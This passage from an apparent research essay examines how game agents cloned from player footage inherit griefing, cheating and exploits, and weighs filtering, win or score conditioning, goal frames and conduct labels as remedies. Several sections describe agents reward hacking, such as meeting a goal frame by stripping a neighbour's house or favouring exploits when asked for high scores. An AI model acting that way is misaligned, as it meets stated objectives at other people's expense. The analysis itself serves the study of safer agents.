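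The same experiment shows that a bot can match a human statistic more closely than another bot and still seem less human. The game's own bots were closer than MLMove to the professionals in how long players survived, but the judges ranked them last. MLMove was nearly twice as close as either of the other bots in where players went on the map, which seems to have mattered more to the judges, who watched from above.

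Neither test can show how a bot without malice would seem over a whole evening of play. The navigation videos had no fighting, and half of the Counter-Strike videos were shorter than 17 seconds. Eight such rounds could easily contain no misconduct. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe "tilt", a state in which frustrated players make worse decisions and may become aggressive. A bot teammate that never tilts might eventually seem odd, but few people would complain.

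### What counts as a vice in a game

The recordings behind MLMove include about 29,000 kills, nearly all of them a normal part of playing Counter-Strike. The rules of some games also call for lying. In Among Us, a few players secretly become imposters, who must murder the rest without being found out. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft version for agents based on vision-language models, with two imposters and six crewmates in each match. The crewmates do small jobs around the map and meet to vote on whom to throw out.

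In 48 recorded matches, the researchers identified 23 kinds of deception, such as pretending to do a job, inventing an alibi and reporting a body after committing the murder. Pretending to be an ordinary crewmate was especially characteristic of the winning models. An agent trained on Among Us recordings with every lie removed would play the imposter badly and let its partner down. But a crewmate who wastes time pretending to work spoils the game for their own side. One of the 23 deceptions is sacrificing the other imposter to look innocent, which the rules allow but the partner may resent.

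Players follow custom where a game has no explicit rule. In the role-playing game The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, a player can put a basket over a shopkeeper's head and steal everything in the shop unseen. Świechowski and Ślęzak give this as an example of social norms that the game failed to enforce. Oblivion is a single-player game, so no real person is robbed, but the same inputs could be griefing in a shared world where another person owned the shop. Players disagree about greedy play even within the same game, since some groups take turns with treasure while others let whoever reaches it first keep it.

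Blackburn and Kwak note that leaving a match early is a serious offence in League of Legends, because a team one player short seldom recovers, but that other games typically don't treat it as toxic. They also cite research finding that griefers sometimes don't recognise their own behaviour as griefing. Victims' complaints aren't reliable evidence of griefing either. Players of Dota 2, a similar game, say that some people use its reporting system to harass innocent players.

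### Whether rules, consent or intent can define harm

A general definition of harmful play would have to account for borderline cases such as feeding. A League of Legends player who keeps walking alone into the enemy team may be a beginner or may be taking revenge for a failed surrender vote.

The software's rules don't help, because they let players die as often as they like. League's rules of conduct forbid only intentional feeding. Players could also report someone for being unskilled, but Blackburn and Kwak found no such reports in the cases they collected from the Tribunal, where volunteers voted on whether to punish a player. They believe the game's maker deliberately left those reports out.

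Consent seems more promising, but it can't separate a saboteur from a hopeless beginner without an appeal to what each was trying to do. The teammates never agreed to be sabotaged, but they agreed to a beginner only in the sense that anyone who joins a match with strangers accepts the risk, and the same could be said of a saboteur. Consent does settle some other cases. If five friends play as a team and all find it funny to run at the enemy and die, they have done each other no harm.

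The remaining test is intent, which gives the right answer for people but is hard to establish. A player reached the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. The volunteers then saw up to five of those matches, with the scores and everything the players had typed, and could skip a case they found too difficult. Even with that evidence, the accused might sincerely have thought the match was lost and wanted to end it.

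Intent is a much less useful test for a cloned agent. An agent that maps pictures to key presses has no grudge about the vote, so a definition based on intent would never apply to it, even if its behavior made its teammates lose the match.

A more workable test for agents is to ask what an honest player of similar skill would have done. A model like Maia, trained on honest players at one rating, could estimate this. Suppose such players walk alone into the enemy team at 2 per cent of opportunities, while deliberate feeders do so at 60 per cent. If a player does it at three opportunities in a row, the odds that they are feeding deliberately rise by a factor of 30³, or 27,000. Even if only one player in 1,000 feeds deliberately, the odds are then about 27 to 1 that this player is doing so.

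That calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the three deaths as independent. Confused beginners and agents stuck in a loop both tend to repeat mistakes. Whether the deaths were deliberate or mistaken matters for punishing a person, but a developer would want to fix the agent either way. The comparison is less useful for greed play and exploits, because somebody first has to decide which players count as honest.

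## Whether misconduct can be filtered out of the footage

A developer with many recordings from honest players could train an agent on those alone. Most developers start with mixed footage and would have to find and delete the misconduct before training. The difficulty depends partly on how much misconduct the footage contains.

### How much misconduct there is

Game publishers count cheating more carefully than griefing. EA (2026), which publishes the shooter Battlefield 6, reported that the share of the game's matches with at least one cheater rose from 5.52 to 6.59 per cent during June. The count includes players EA only suspects of cheating. EA (2026) explained in an earlier update that it also revises the figures as evidence comes in, and its estimate for the last day of 2025 fell from 3.09 to 2.28 per cent within about a month.

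Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and the shooter VALORANT, gives lower figures. Koskinas, one of its anti-cheat developers, reported in */dev* in 2024, under the name mirageofpenguins, that one in 200 ranked League games had a "scripter", someone whose software plays part of the game for them. In January 2025 Koskinas wrote in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* that fewer than 1 per cent of ranked VALORANT games worldwide had a cheater. In Brazil the share had briefly reached 10 per cent while Riot's staff were on holiday.

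The share of recordings made by cheaters is smaller than the share of matches with a cheater. A League match usually has ten players, so if one match in 200 has a single scripter, only about one player's recording in 2,000 would train an agent to play like a scripter.

Surveys tend to count griefing together with insults. *Hate and Harassment Present in Almost Half of Online Multiplayer Gaming Sessions* (2025) describes tests by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American civil rights group, in which the abuse ranged from racial slurs and trash-talk to disrupted play. GamesIndustry.biz's *Survey finds growing harassment among US gamers* covers an older ADL survey in which 81 per cent of respondents had experienced harassment, which included both griefing and name-calling. An agent that cannot chat could not copy much of this abuse.

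The closest figures to a griefing rate come from Riot Games' *An Update on Player Dynamics*, which covers 2021 and 2022. About 27 in every 1,000 VALORANT players were away from their keyboards during a match, though some of these were bots collecting experience points. Riot also received about 240 million player reports a month across its games, but reports are weak evidence because people also report teammates for playing badly and sometimes report innocent players out of malice. Players reported someone's text chat in 120 million games, and Riot found an offence in 13 million of them, or about one in nine.

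Measured rates also depend heavily on the detector. In 2025 Riot widened its automatic detection in League to cover behaviour that makes a match miserable without necessarily losing it, such as following a teammate around all game. Riot predicted ten times as many bans a day for ruining games (Riot Games, */dev*) and later confirmed the increase (Riot Games, */dev*, 2025). Players' behaviour presumably didn't change that much in one update, so the earlier ban counts must have missed most of what Riot now punishes.

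None of these figures measures the share of playing time that is misconduct. For competitive team games, a share of 0.1 to a few per cent seems plausible.

### Why published video differs from ordinary play

People choose what to upload, which affects how much misconduct the footage contains. Someone making prank videos has good reason to wreck a stranger's house on camera, but someone making a beginner's guide has little. Koskinas describes TikTok advertisements that show people using cheats. A collection of tutorials therefore probably contains less misconduct than ordinary play, and a collection of popular clips may contain more.

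VPT's training results hint that published play differs from how paid contractors play. As the base agent trained on web video, its prediction loss kept falling on web video held back from training, but began to rise on the contractors' recordings after seven passes through the data. Baker and colleagues suggested that the contractors might play differently, or that their recordings might look different.

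NitroGen's footage comes from 818 people, who supplied about 87 hours each on average before filtering. With so few contributors, a handful of habitual griefers or glitch hunters could noticeably change what the agent learns.

### What the existing filters remove

VPT's team filtered its videos twice. They first rejected any video whose title or description contained a banned word, such as "playstation", "timelapse", "animation" or "multiplayer". They wanted footage that resembled their test environment, in which the agent plays alone on a computer. This step left the 270,000 hours of footage.

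The second filter used the images in the video. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, sorted 8,800 frames into three groups: clean survival mode, survival mode with clutter such as a channel logo, and everything else. They recognised survival mode by the hearts and hunger bar at the bottom of the screen. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three frames from each second of video. They kept videos in which at least 80 per cent of the frames were clean, then extracted the clean stretches lasting five seconds or more, which left 70,000 hours. Baker and colleagues thought this filter would probably have been unnecessary with a large enough model and enough data, and used it mainly for simplicity and to save computation.

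A video of someone blowing up a neighbour's house would pass the second filter as long as the hearts were visible and there was no logo. Banning the word "multiplayer" excludes more griefing, because people playing alone have no one else to grief. But it misses videos of shared worlds that don't have that word, or another banned one, in the title or description.

The filter also removes examples of restraint. VPT's footage probably has few scenes in which a player walks past a stranger's house and leaves it alone. It has many scenes of players chopping wood and emptying village chests, which belong to no other player. If someone put the agent on a shared server, it might treat a wooden house as a supply of wood. So the filter probably lowered the overall rate of misconduct, but it gave the agent little chance to learn how people behave when they have an opportunity to misbehave.

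NitroGen's footage was filtered only by player activity. Magne and colleagues found that training on all 71,000 hours made the agent do nothing too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a joystick at least half the time. That left 40,000 hours. This filter removes one kind of griefing, idling while teammates fight, along with much legitimate waiting. Most other misconduct involves frequent input, so the filter would probably keep it. If 1 per cent of the original footage was active misconduct and all of it survived the cut, those 710 hours would make up 1.8 per cent of the remaining footage.

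NitroGen's choice of games probably keeps out more misconduct than its filter does. Just over half its hours of footage come from action role-playing games and platformers, which people mostly play alone. The filter keeps the speedrunners' glitches, because players are usually pressing buttons when they perform them. Those glitches would matter if the agent also used them in multiplayer games.

### How a conduct filter would work

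To filter by conduct, a developer needs conduct labels, which mark stretches of play as acceptable or unacceptable regardless of the result. A studio can derive these from its own match records, which show where every player was and who damaged whom. A laboratory that has downloaded videos from the web has only the picture and sound.

GrieferLens, a tool for team games like League of Legends, is the most direct attempt to label griefers from match records. *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool looks for idling, feeding, not taking part, and three ways of taking over a teammate's position or resources. A program first applies rules written with experts' help, which miss at most 10 per cent of griefers. An expert then checks the flagged players on a timeline that highlights suspicious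 moments.

In one match the program flagged a player whose role was to protect teammates. The timeline showed the player collecting resources alone in the enemy's half of the map for more than 30 seconds while the rest of the team lost the deciding fight. The expert labelled the player a griefer. Experts needed about 5 minutes to review a match this way, compared with 25 to watch the video, and found mistakes in some earlier labels.

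Fully automatic judgments have been less reliable, at least in older work. Blackburn and Kwak trained a classifier on 1.46 million Tribunal cases, using 534 measurements of performance, reports and chat. Judged against the volunteers' verdicts, it correctly distinguished guilty from innocent players about 80 per cent of the time. Riot Games later built a detector for intentional feeding that uses seven measurements, and reports that false alarms have become extremely rare. The company still describes feeding as much harder to detect than idling.

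A studio could also delete every recording from players it has banned. This would remove the worst offenders but miss most players who misbehave. Riot estimates that 95 per cent of disruptive players are disruptive only sometimes, and many of them will never be banned.

The most accurate cheat detectors use information that a video doesn't contain. Fewer than one in 10,000 of Riot's anti-cheat bans in League were for software or behaviour that wasn't cheating in the game, according to mirageofpenguins, but that system runs on the player's computer. The model in *AntiCheatPT* (Loo, Luzkov and Burelli, 2025) used only gameplay data, from 795 matches of Counter-Strike 2, and classified 89 per cent of short stretches of play correctly. If it were equally accurate on cheats and honest players, and 1 per cent of stretches contained cheating, only about one in 13 of the stretches it flagged would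 contain real cheating.

Following a player for longer helps, because several suspicious moments are better evidence than one. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues, 2026) found this critical for avoiding false accusations. Some detectors might work on downloaded video. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects aiming software from only the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. An inverse dynamics model recovers mouse movements from video, and those movements change the same two angles. It is unclear whether the model recovers them precisely enough to reveal a cheat.

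Training a detector also requires examples. Bertin, Dacier and Bromberg (2026), in *Cheating in Multiplayer Online Games*, found no labelled data on cheats that disrupt network traffic, so they built software that carries out such cheats during a game and logs each one. A similar approach might work for griefing. A studio could pay people to grief one another in private matches, record exactly when they do it, and train a detector on the labelled matches.

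Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and video, are the obvious choice for footage without match records. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the P2P agent, already uses them to cut non-gameplay out of web video and to describe what a player seems to be trying to do. A developer could ask the same models whether the player is attacking a teammate. But such models often process only about one frame a second, so they can miss a single hit.

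Vision-language models have a mixed record on the simpler task of detecting glitches. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026) tested one model on 19,738 frames from 41 hours of real gameplay, asking whether each frame showed a visual bug. Half of the frames it flagged were false alarms, and it misjudged 28 per cent of all frames. Current models struggled with the harder task in *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026), which was to find glitches in raw video and tell them apart from strange things the designers intended.

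Newer models will probably do better at this, but misconduct is also hard to identify because it often looks normal on screen. A player duplicating gold may seem to be just opening and closing a chest. Harmless play can also look like griefing. If five friends agreed beforehand to blow up each other's houses, no model can detect that agreement from a clip of the explosions.

### What a good filter would leave

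Suppose a developer has 40,000 hours of footage, of which 1 per cent, or 400 hours, is misconduct. A filter catches 90 per cent of the misconduct and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. It removes 360 hours of misconduct and misses 40. It also removes 792 of the 39,600 good hours, leaving 38,808. If m is the original share of misconduct, c the share caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of misconduct in what remains is

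m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

which here comes to about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the original rate. More than two thirds of the deleted footage was harmless.

When misconduct is rarer, the filter discards more good footage for each hour of bad footage it removes. If only 0.1 per cent of the footage were misconduct, the same filter would remove 36 bad hours and about 799 good ones. People could rescue most of the good footage by checking what the filter flagged. In the first case, they would have 1,152 hours of video to check, which would take about 230 hours if they could work at five times real-time speed, as the GrieferLens experts did.

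The filter also lowers the rate per opportunity. In the earlier invented example, players wreck 20 per cent of the bases they come across. If the filter works equally well in those scenes, players wreck the base in about 2.5 per cent of the scenes that remain. An agent that copies this rate and visits five bases in an evening would have about a 12 per cent chance of wrecking at least one, compared with 67 per cent without the filter.

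But the filter's mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A detector that catches 90 per cent of all misconduct might catch every explosion but miss almost every player who quietly blocks a doorway. An agent trained on the filtered footage would seldom blow anything up, but it might block doorways as often as one trained on the unfiltered footage. If the filter caught only half of the wrecked bases, the rate in those scenes would still be about 11 per cent.

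### What the agent might lose

Losing 1,152 hours out of 40,000 should barely affect an agent's general skill. Yue and colleagues trained models on between 6 and 100 per cent of about 7,000 hours of play, and fitted the results to

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting keys on play held back from training, D is the number of frames used, and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. For their largest model, the exponent α was about 0.23. With that exponent, removing 2.9 per cent of the frames raises the second term by only about 0.7 per cent. Even removing half of them would raise it by only 18 per cent.

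That estimate assumes the deleted frames are typical, but those deleted by mistake may not be. A filter for attacks on teammates will probably make most of its mistakes in crowded fights, where friends and enemies stand close together. The agent would then have fewer examples of the situations where it most needs to tell them apart.

An agent trained on filtered footage could also lose the ability to recognise misconduct, which it might need to defend itself or help a victim. In a ten-player team game, a developer can avoid much of this by removing only the griefer's recording. The other nine players' recordings still show what the griefer did and how people responded.

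Another option, similar to the weighting behind the text-adventure agent GALAD, is to keep the griefer's footage but not train the agent to imitate the bad parts. The cloning loss becomes

Σₜ −mₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where mₜ is 0 at moments labelled as misconduct and 1 everywhere else. The agent still receives those frames as context for what comes next, but nothing rewards it for predicting the griefer's actions. Yue and colleagues already do this for a different reason. When their agent got stuck during a trial, a person briefly took over to free it, and they later trained the agent on the person's actions while ignoring its own.

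Masking also teaches an agent to stop misbehaving. If a player knocks one block out of a neighbour's wall and then walks away, the agent sees both actions but learns only to walk away. The method still depends on accurate labels, and an agent with a very short memory would gain little from the extra context.

Language models that benefited from harmful training material are weak evidence for keeping griefing in gameplay footage, because they learned either from rewritten text, which has no equivalent in gameplay, or from more harmful material than most games would probably supply. GPT-2's training text suggests that filtering by source alone can miss a lot of harmful material. Filtering still has a clear advantage over correcting the agent later, because fine-tuning can weaken a correction but is less likely to produce a habit the agent never learned.

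### Paying people to play

A developer can avoid some of these problems by commissioning the recordings. Yue and colleagues did this for the 8,300-hour P2P collection, which they released in January 2026. They told experienced players to record only active play.

Software then checked each video for signs of poor quality. It flagged a video if the player held one key for more than 60 per cent of the frames, pressed more than six keys at once or did too little. It also flagged play to which a small cloned agent assigned too low a probability. People reviewed every flagged video and a random sample of the others, and they checked players with fewer accepted hours more often.

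The researchers don't describe any check on players' conduct. The test for improbable play might catch some griefing, because a cloned agent assigns a low probability to actions that few players take. But the test scores the whole recording, so a few seconds of sabotage in an otherwise ordinary match would hardly change the result.

Paying players also doesn't remove aggression that is part of the game. The collection includes Grand Theft Auto V and Goat Simulator, where much of the fun is causing havoc, as well as team games such as Left 4 Dead 2. A contractor can play all of them as their makers intended and still supply many examples of hitting bystanders. A developer would have to decide whether one agent should learn from all of these games, or at least make sure the agent can tell them apart.

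Still, people who know that their employer may watch the recording have a reason to behave. VPT's contractors apparently behaved, although they had few opportunities to annoy anyone else. At VPT's rate of $20 an hour, 40,000 hours would cost $800,000, before fees and checking. That is far more than downloading video costs, but a well-funded company like General Intuition could afford it.

A small commissioned collection may be more useful than a large one, because it can include the examples of restraint that VPT's filter removed. A developer could put contractors in a shared world and ask them to play normally while respecting each other's property. At the same rate, 100 hours of recordings would cost about $2,000. They would show people with axes walking past other players' houses, and filtering can't add that behavior to footage that lacks it. Nobody appears to have tested how many such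 hours an agent would need.

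## Whether asking for good outcomes selects against misconduct

Outcome conditioning seems to spare developers the work of finding misconduct in the footage and filtering it out. The developer keeps all the recordings, labels each one with the match result, and trains an agent to predict what a player did given the screen and the result. When the agent plays, the developer sets the result to a win. If griefers mostly lose, an agent that plays like a winner should grief less.

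A studio already knows who won each match, so these labels cost it almost nothing. Whether they help depends on how misconduct affects results.

### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, set out a simple way to train such an agent. They wrote each recording as a sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is the state of the game, a is the action, and R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T is the return-to-go, meaning all the points scored from moment t until the end of the game at T. A network with the design of GPT learns to predict each action from what comes before it, by ordinary cloning. To use the agent, a developer picks a starting value for R̂, such as 100 points. If the agent then scores 10, the program lowers the target to 90, and so on until the game ends.

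The paper illustrates the idea with a small map of linked locations, where every step that doesn't reach the goal loses one point. The network trained only on random walks, but when the researchers asked for the highest possible return at each location, it produced the shortest routes.

On the Atari game Breakout, the agent scored 268 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. An identical network without the return-to-go scored 139. On Pong, the scores were 106 with it and 85 without it, and on two other games they were similar. The recordings came from another AI agent as it learned to play, so they included a lot of poor play but no malicious play.

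Chen and colleagues also compared their method, Decision Transformer, with cloning only the top-scoring 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data, mostly on simulated robots. In most cases Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these clones. Its use of a target score therefore works much like throwing away the low-scoring recordings, except that the agent still learns from them. Asking for a high score can't be expected to remove misconduct that scores well.

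### Asking for a win

The effect on misconduct follows from Bayes' rule. In situation h, the chance that a recorded player takes action a and goes on to win can be written in two ways:

P(a | h) · P(win | h, a) = P(win | h) · P(a | h, win)

Dividing by P(win | h), which is the same for every action, gives

P(a | h, win) ∝ P(a | h) · P(win | h, a)

A perfect clone that is asked for a win takes each action in proportion to the product of how often players took it and how often they won after taking it.

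Suppose honest players win 50 per cent of their matches, while 5 per cent of players cheat and win 80 per cent. Cheats who win make up 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent of all players, and honest winners make up 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 per cent. Cheats are then 4 / 51.5, or 7.8 per cent, of the winners. The table repeats the calculation for two other groups, again assuming that each makes up 5 per cent of players and that the rest win half their matches.

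| What 5% of players do | How often they win | Share when the agent is asked for a win | Share when it is asked for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 80% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Sabotage their own team | 20% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Taunt opponents | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Asking an agent for a win makes it less likely to copy misconduct that loses matches and more likely to copy misconduct that wins them. It doesn't change how often the agent copies misconduct that has no effect on the result.

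The last column matters because a studio may want an opponent that beginners can beat. Chen and colleagues note that a developer can ask for failure as easily as success. An agent asked to lose would make more genuine mistakes, but it would also copy more from players who lost on purpose. As a beginner's teammate, it would be worse than an agent asked for no particular outcome.

The 80 per cent is the human cheaters' win rate, which a clone wouldn't necessarily share. An agent that copies someone who could see through walls aims at blank walls without knowing who is behind them. Asking for a win makes this habit more common even though it no longer helps. An exploit that uses only ordinary inputs would still work for the agent, so asking for a win would produce both the misconduct and its benefits.

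Averages over whole matches also hide what happens in particular situations. Suppose a team is so far behind that honest players win only 5 per cent of the time, while cheats still win 50 per cent. If 5 per cent of players cheat at that point, asking for a win raises the share of cheating to about 34 per cent. When a match is nearly won, asking for a win barely reduces sabotage. If honest players win 95 per cent of the time from there and saboteurs win 90 per cent, a 5 per cent share of sabotage falls only to about 4.7 per cent.

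Asking a clone for a win can also make an action more frequent if winners do it more often, even if it doesn't help them win. Suppose strong players are more inclined to taunt a dead opponent by crouching over the body, so that 15 per cent of eventual winners do it after a kill, compared with 5 per cent of eventual losers. If half of all players win, the overall rate is 10 per cent, but a clone asked for a win would do it 15 per cent of the time.

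### Asking for an expert's score

Asking an agent for a high score can be a much stronger request than asking it for a win. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps of play by learning agents at every level from beginner to expert. They deliberately kept the bad play, arguing that it is more varied than good play and may teach the network what poor decisions lead to. They also argued that expert and inexpert play are hard to separate because skill is a matter of degree. Good and bad conduct could be hard to separate for the same reason.

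A single target score would not suit 41 different games, so the network predicts for itself which returns are likely from the current position. The program then tilts that prediction towards high returns, multiplying the probability of each return R by

e^(κ(R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where the returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, and κ, which sets the strength of the tilt, is 10. It draws a return from the tilted distribution, and the network chooses an action to match. This repeats at every step, so the target stays high but plausible. Leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, the agent averaged 126 per cent of a human player's score, compared with 101 per cent for the play it had learned from.

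The tilt can make a very rare exploit common. Suppose one player in 1,000 uses an exploit that leads to a return of 100, and everyone else gets 40. The extra 60 points are half the range, so the tilt multiplies the exploit's weight by e⁵, or about 148, relative to ordinary play. The agent would then use the exploit about 13 per cent of the time. Asking for a win could increase its use far less. If the other players win half their matches and the exploit never fails, its share would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

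Researchers are still refining how such agents get their targets, as in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats "trajectory stitching", which means combining the good part of one recording with the good part of another, as the central limitation of the approach. Several newer variants aim to stitch recordings better.

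The weakness would affect conduct as well as skill. A League of Legends player might play well for 20 minutes, then die on purpose after a failed surrender vote. If the team loses, the 20 good minutes get the same label as the sabotage. Another player might torment a teammate for five minutes and still win, in which case the whole recording, including the abuse, is labeled as winning play.

### Luck

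An agent asked for a high score imitates players who got one, including those who took a foolish risk and got lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this failure, which occurs because players don't fully control their results.

Suppose a player can choose a safe move that always lands halfway up the scale of returns, or a gamble that reaches the top one time in ten and the bottom the other nine. The gamble is much worse on average. But only gamblers ever reached the top, so an agent asked for the top score gambles every time. Tilting the returns as Lee and colleagues did doesn't solve this. With κ at 10, the safe move gets a weight of e⁵, or 148, and the gamble gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × 1, or about 2,200. If players had chosen the two equally often, the agent would favour the gamble by about 15 to 1.

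In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues proved that the approach finds the best way to play only under stronger assumptions than older methods need. One assumption is that the game responds to actions almost predictably, which is rarely true of a match against strangers.

In a team game, a player's result depends heavily on the other players. The saboteurs in the example won 20 per cent of their matches, presumably because their teammates made up for them or the other side had a saboteur too. Because of those wins, asking for a win reduces sabotage to 2.1 per cent, not to zero. In a shooter with 32 players on each side, one saboteur might lower the team's chance of winning only from 50 to 49 per cent. Asking for a win would then reduce sabotage only from 5 to 4.9 per cent.

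Paster and colleagues proposed grouping similar recordings and labelling each with its group's average result, so that good and bad luck cancel out. A studio could do something similar by labelling each recording with the player's average result over hundreds of matches. In the invented population, that average would be 20 per cent for saboteurs, 50 for honest players and 80 for cheats. A request for 50 per cent would exclude both saboteurs and cheats, but a request for 80 would select only cheats. Labels based on single matches mix cheats with honest players who won by luck, so removing the luck makes a request for high results more dangerous. Real data would be messier, because honest players differ in skill and ranked games match people so that most win about half the time.

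An agent can also handle luck by learning how the game responds to its actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and then practises inside it. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It did much better than the version of VPT trained only on recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. An agent that can try a gamble many times in a simulation should be less likely to mistake one lucky recording for a good strategy. But it would still learn any exploit that the simulation reproduces and the reward favours.

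### Asking for a goal

Minecraft has no score in ordinary play, and much of its griefing has nothing to do with winning. Developers of Minecraft agents tend to ask for a particular event or scene rather than a high score. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) spent about $60 on computing to adapt VPT's base agent to follow such requests.

Their method treats whatever happened in the recording as the player's goal. A program picks a later moment in a stretch of play and summarises the 16 frames leading up to it, using a separate network trained to match Minecraft video with speech. That summary becomes the goal for everything the player did beforehand. If the player ends up beside a felled tree, the preceding actions become an example of how to fell a tree, whether or not the player had planned to. The team applied this to 54 million frames, about a month of play by VPT's contractors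 and VPT itself. A second small network turns a typed instruction into the same kind of summary. It was trained on about 2,000 labelled clips and further examples found or written by software.

The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. At first, though, it often ignored its instruction and carried on with what the base agent would have done. The researchers fixed this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. They hid the goal in 10 per cent of training examples, so that the same network could also act without one. During play, the program computes the network's scores for each action both with and without the goal, and combines them:

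(1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

These scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant. Combined with Bayes' rule, the formula means that the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

P(a | h) · P(goal | h, a)^(1 + λ)

Without guidance, λ is zero and this is the same rule as for a win. A larger λ exaggerates the difference between actions that lead to the goal and actions that don't. If a developer requested a win with λ set to 2, sabotage in the earlier example would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but cheating would rise to about 18 per cent.

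When an agent is given a goal, vandalism may be the quickest way to reach it. In the earlier example, a player stands with an axe beside a neighbour's house, and 3 players in 100 start chopping. If 90 per cent of those who chop have wood a few seconds later, but only 10 per cent of those who walk on do, an agent asked for wood would chop the house about 22 per cent of the time. Nobody asked it to damage anything, and it has no sign that the wood belongs to someone unless that is clear from the screen.

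*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*, released in July 2026 by the robotics company Pantograph, describes a system called Pan. It has 4 billion parameters, eight times as many as VPT's agent. Pan first learns from video without recorded actions. Among other things, it learns a value function, which estimates roughly how likely the player in a video is to reach a given picture later on. It then learns to play from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. The user sets a goal with a single frame, and the company's examples include reaching a village, adding a wooden floor to a house and filling a gap in a village wall.

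An agent given a goal frame of a mended wall could take the blocks from the house next door, because the frame would look the same wherever they came from. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designer didn't want. DeepMind (2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block over. Pantograph's report on Pan includes a section on reward hacking, but a goal frame could lead to griefing even if the agent pursued it exactly as intended.

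A user can ask for damage directly. When an agent is trained with later frames as goals, every recorded event becomes a successful example of something, so from a video of a house blowing up it learns how to reach a picture of a crater. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote in an online discussion that the company had trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video and was considering a public service that would let people put it on their own servers. Alex compared setting Pan's goals to prompting a language model. If that comparison holds, the company may need to screen requests much as language model developers do, and to judge from a picture whether the user owns the house in it.

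### Conduct labels

Unlike a win or a goal, a conduct label describes how the player behaved along the way. A developer could put one before each stretch of play during training, rather than using the labels to delete footage, and then always give the agent the label for acceptable conduct when it plays.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this on small language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In the toxicity experiments, a classifier scored how toxic each sentence in the training text was. Low-scoring sentences got one marker in front of them and high-scoring sentences got another. The models then learned to predict text in the usual way, and the researchers began each request with the marker for acceptable text.

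Labelling reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it, and the models kept their general abilities. It gave the best balance of good conduct and ability of the five methods the paper compared, one of which was filtering. It also worked much better than training on everything and correcting the model afterwards. This counts against the view that agents should imitate everything first, although correction methods have improved a good deal since then.

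Google soon tried the idea on a far larger model. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes adding toxicity markers to a small fraction of the training text, and reports that they gave control over toxicity without harming the model's other abilities. Later work found that Wikipedia's web address makes a language model's output less toxic, which suggests that a label of origin can also help. For gameplay, a video's title or channel might serve the same purpose without extra labeling, since a title such as "beginner's guide" already gives a rough indication of the player's conduct.

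Bayes' rule also shows what labels would do for an agent:

P(a | h, acceptable) ∝ P(a | h) · P(acceptable | h, a)

If the labels were perfect, misconduct would never be labelled acceptable, and the right-hand side would be zero for it whether it won or lost. Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose the labels come from the detector in the filtering example, which catches 90 per cent of misconduct and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else, and the footage comes from the players who wreck 20 per cent of the bases they come across. An agent asked for acceptable play would then wreck 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98), or about 2.5 per cent of them, exactly the same rate as an agent trained on footage filtered by that detector.

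In this idealised case, labelling and filtering therefore lead to the same behaviour. In practice, labelling lets the agent learn general skills from the bad footage and lets the developer strengthen the effect later. Guidance with λ set to 1 would reduce the rate from 2.5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. It would also make the agent avoid behaviour that the detector often flags by mistake, such as fighting in a crowd, and it wouldn't reduce misconduct that the detector never flags.

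A developer can combine the two kinds of label and ask for an acceptable win. With the same detector, this reduces the share of cheating from 7.8 per cent, when the agent is asked only for a win, to about 0.9 per cent in the first example, and from 34 per cent to about 5 per cent in the nearly lost match. The share in the nearly lost match is still as high as it was among the players, because honest comebacks are so rare that cheating that the detector missed makes up a noticeable share of the remaining wins.

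All of this assumes that the agent acts on its label, and STEVE-1's tendency to ignore instructions suggests that it might not always do so. A label also gives the least guidance in situations where misconduct is most likely, because the agent has few examples of acceptable behavior to imitate. For example, few recordings of a player holding explosives at a stranger's door will go on to show acceptable behavior. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on gameplay with conduct labels and counted how often it misbehaves.

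### Who would label the play, and who could ask for the bad mode

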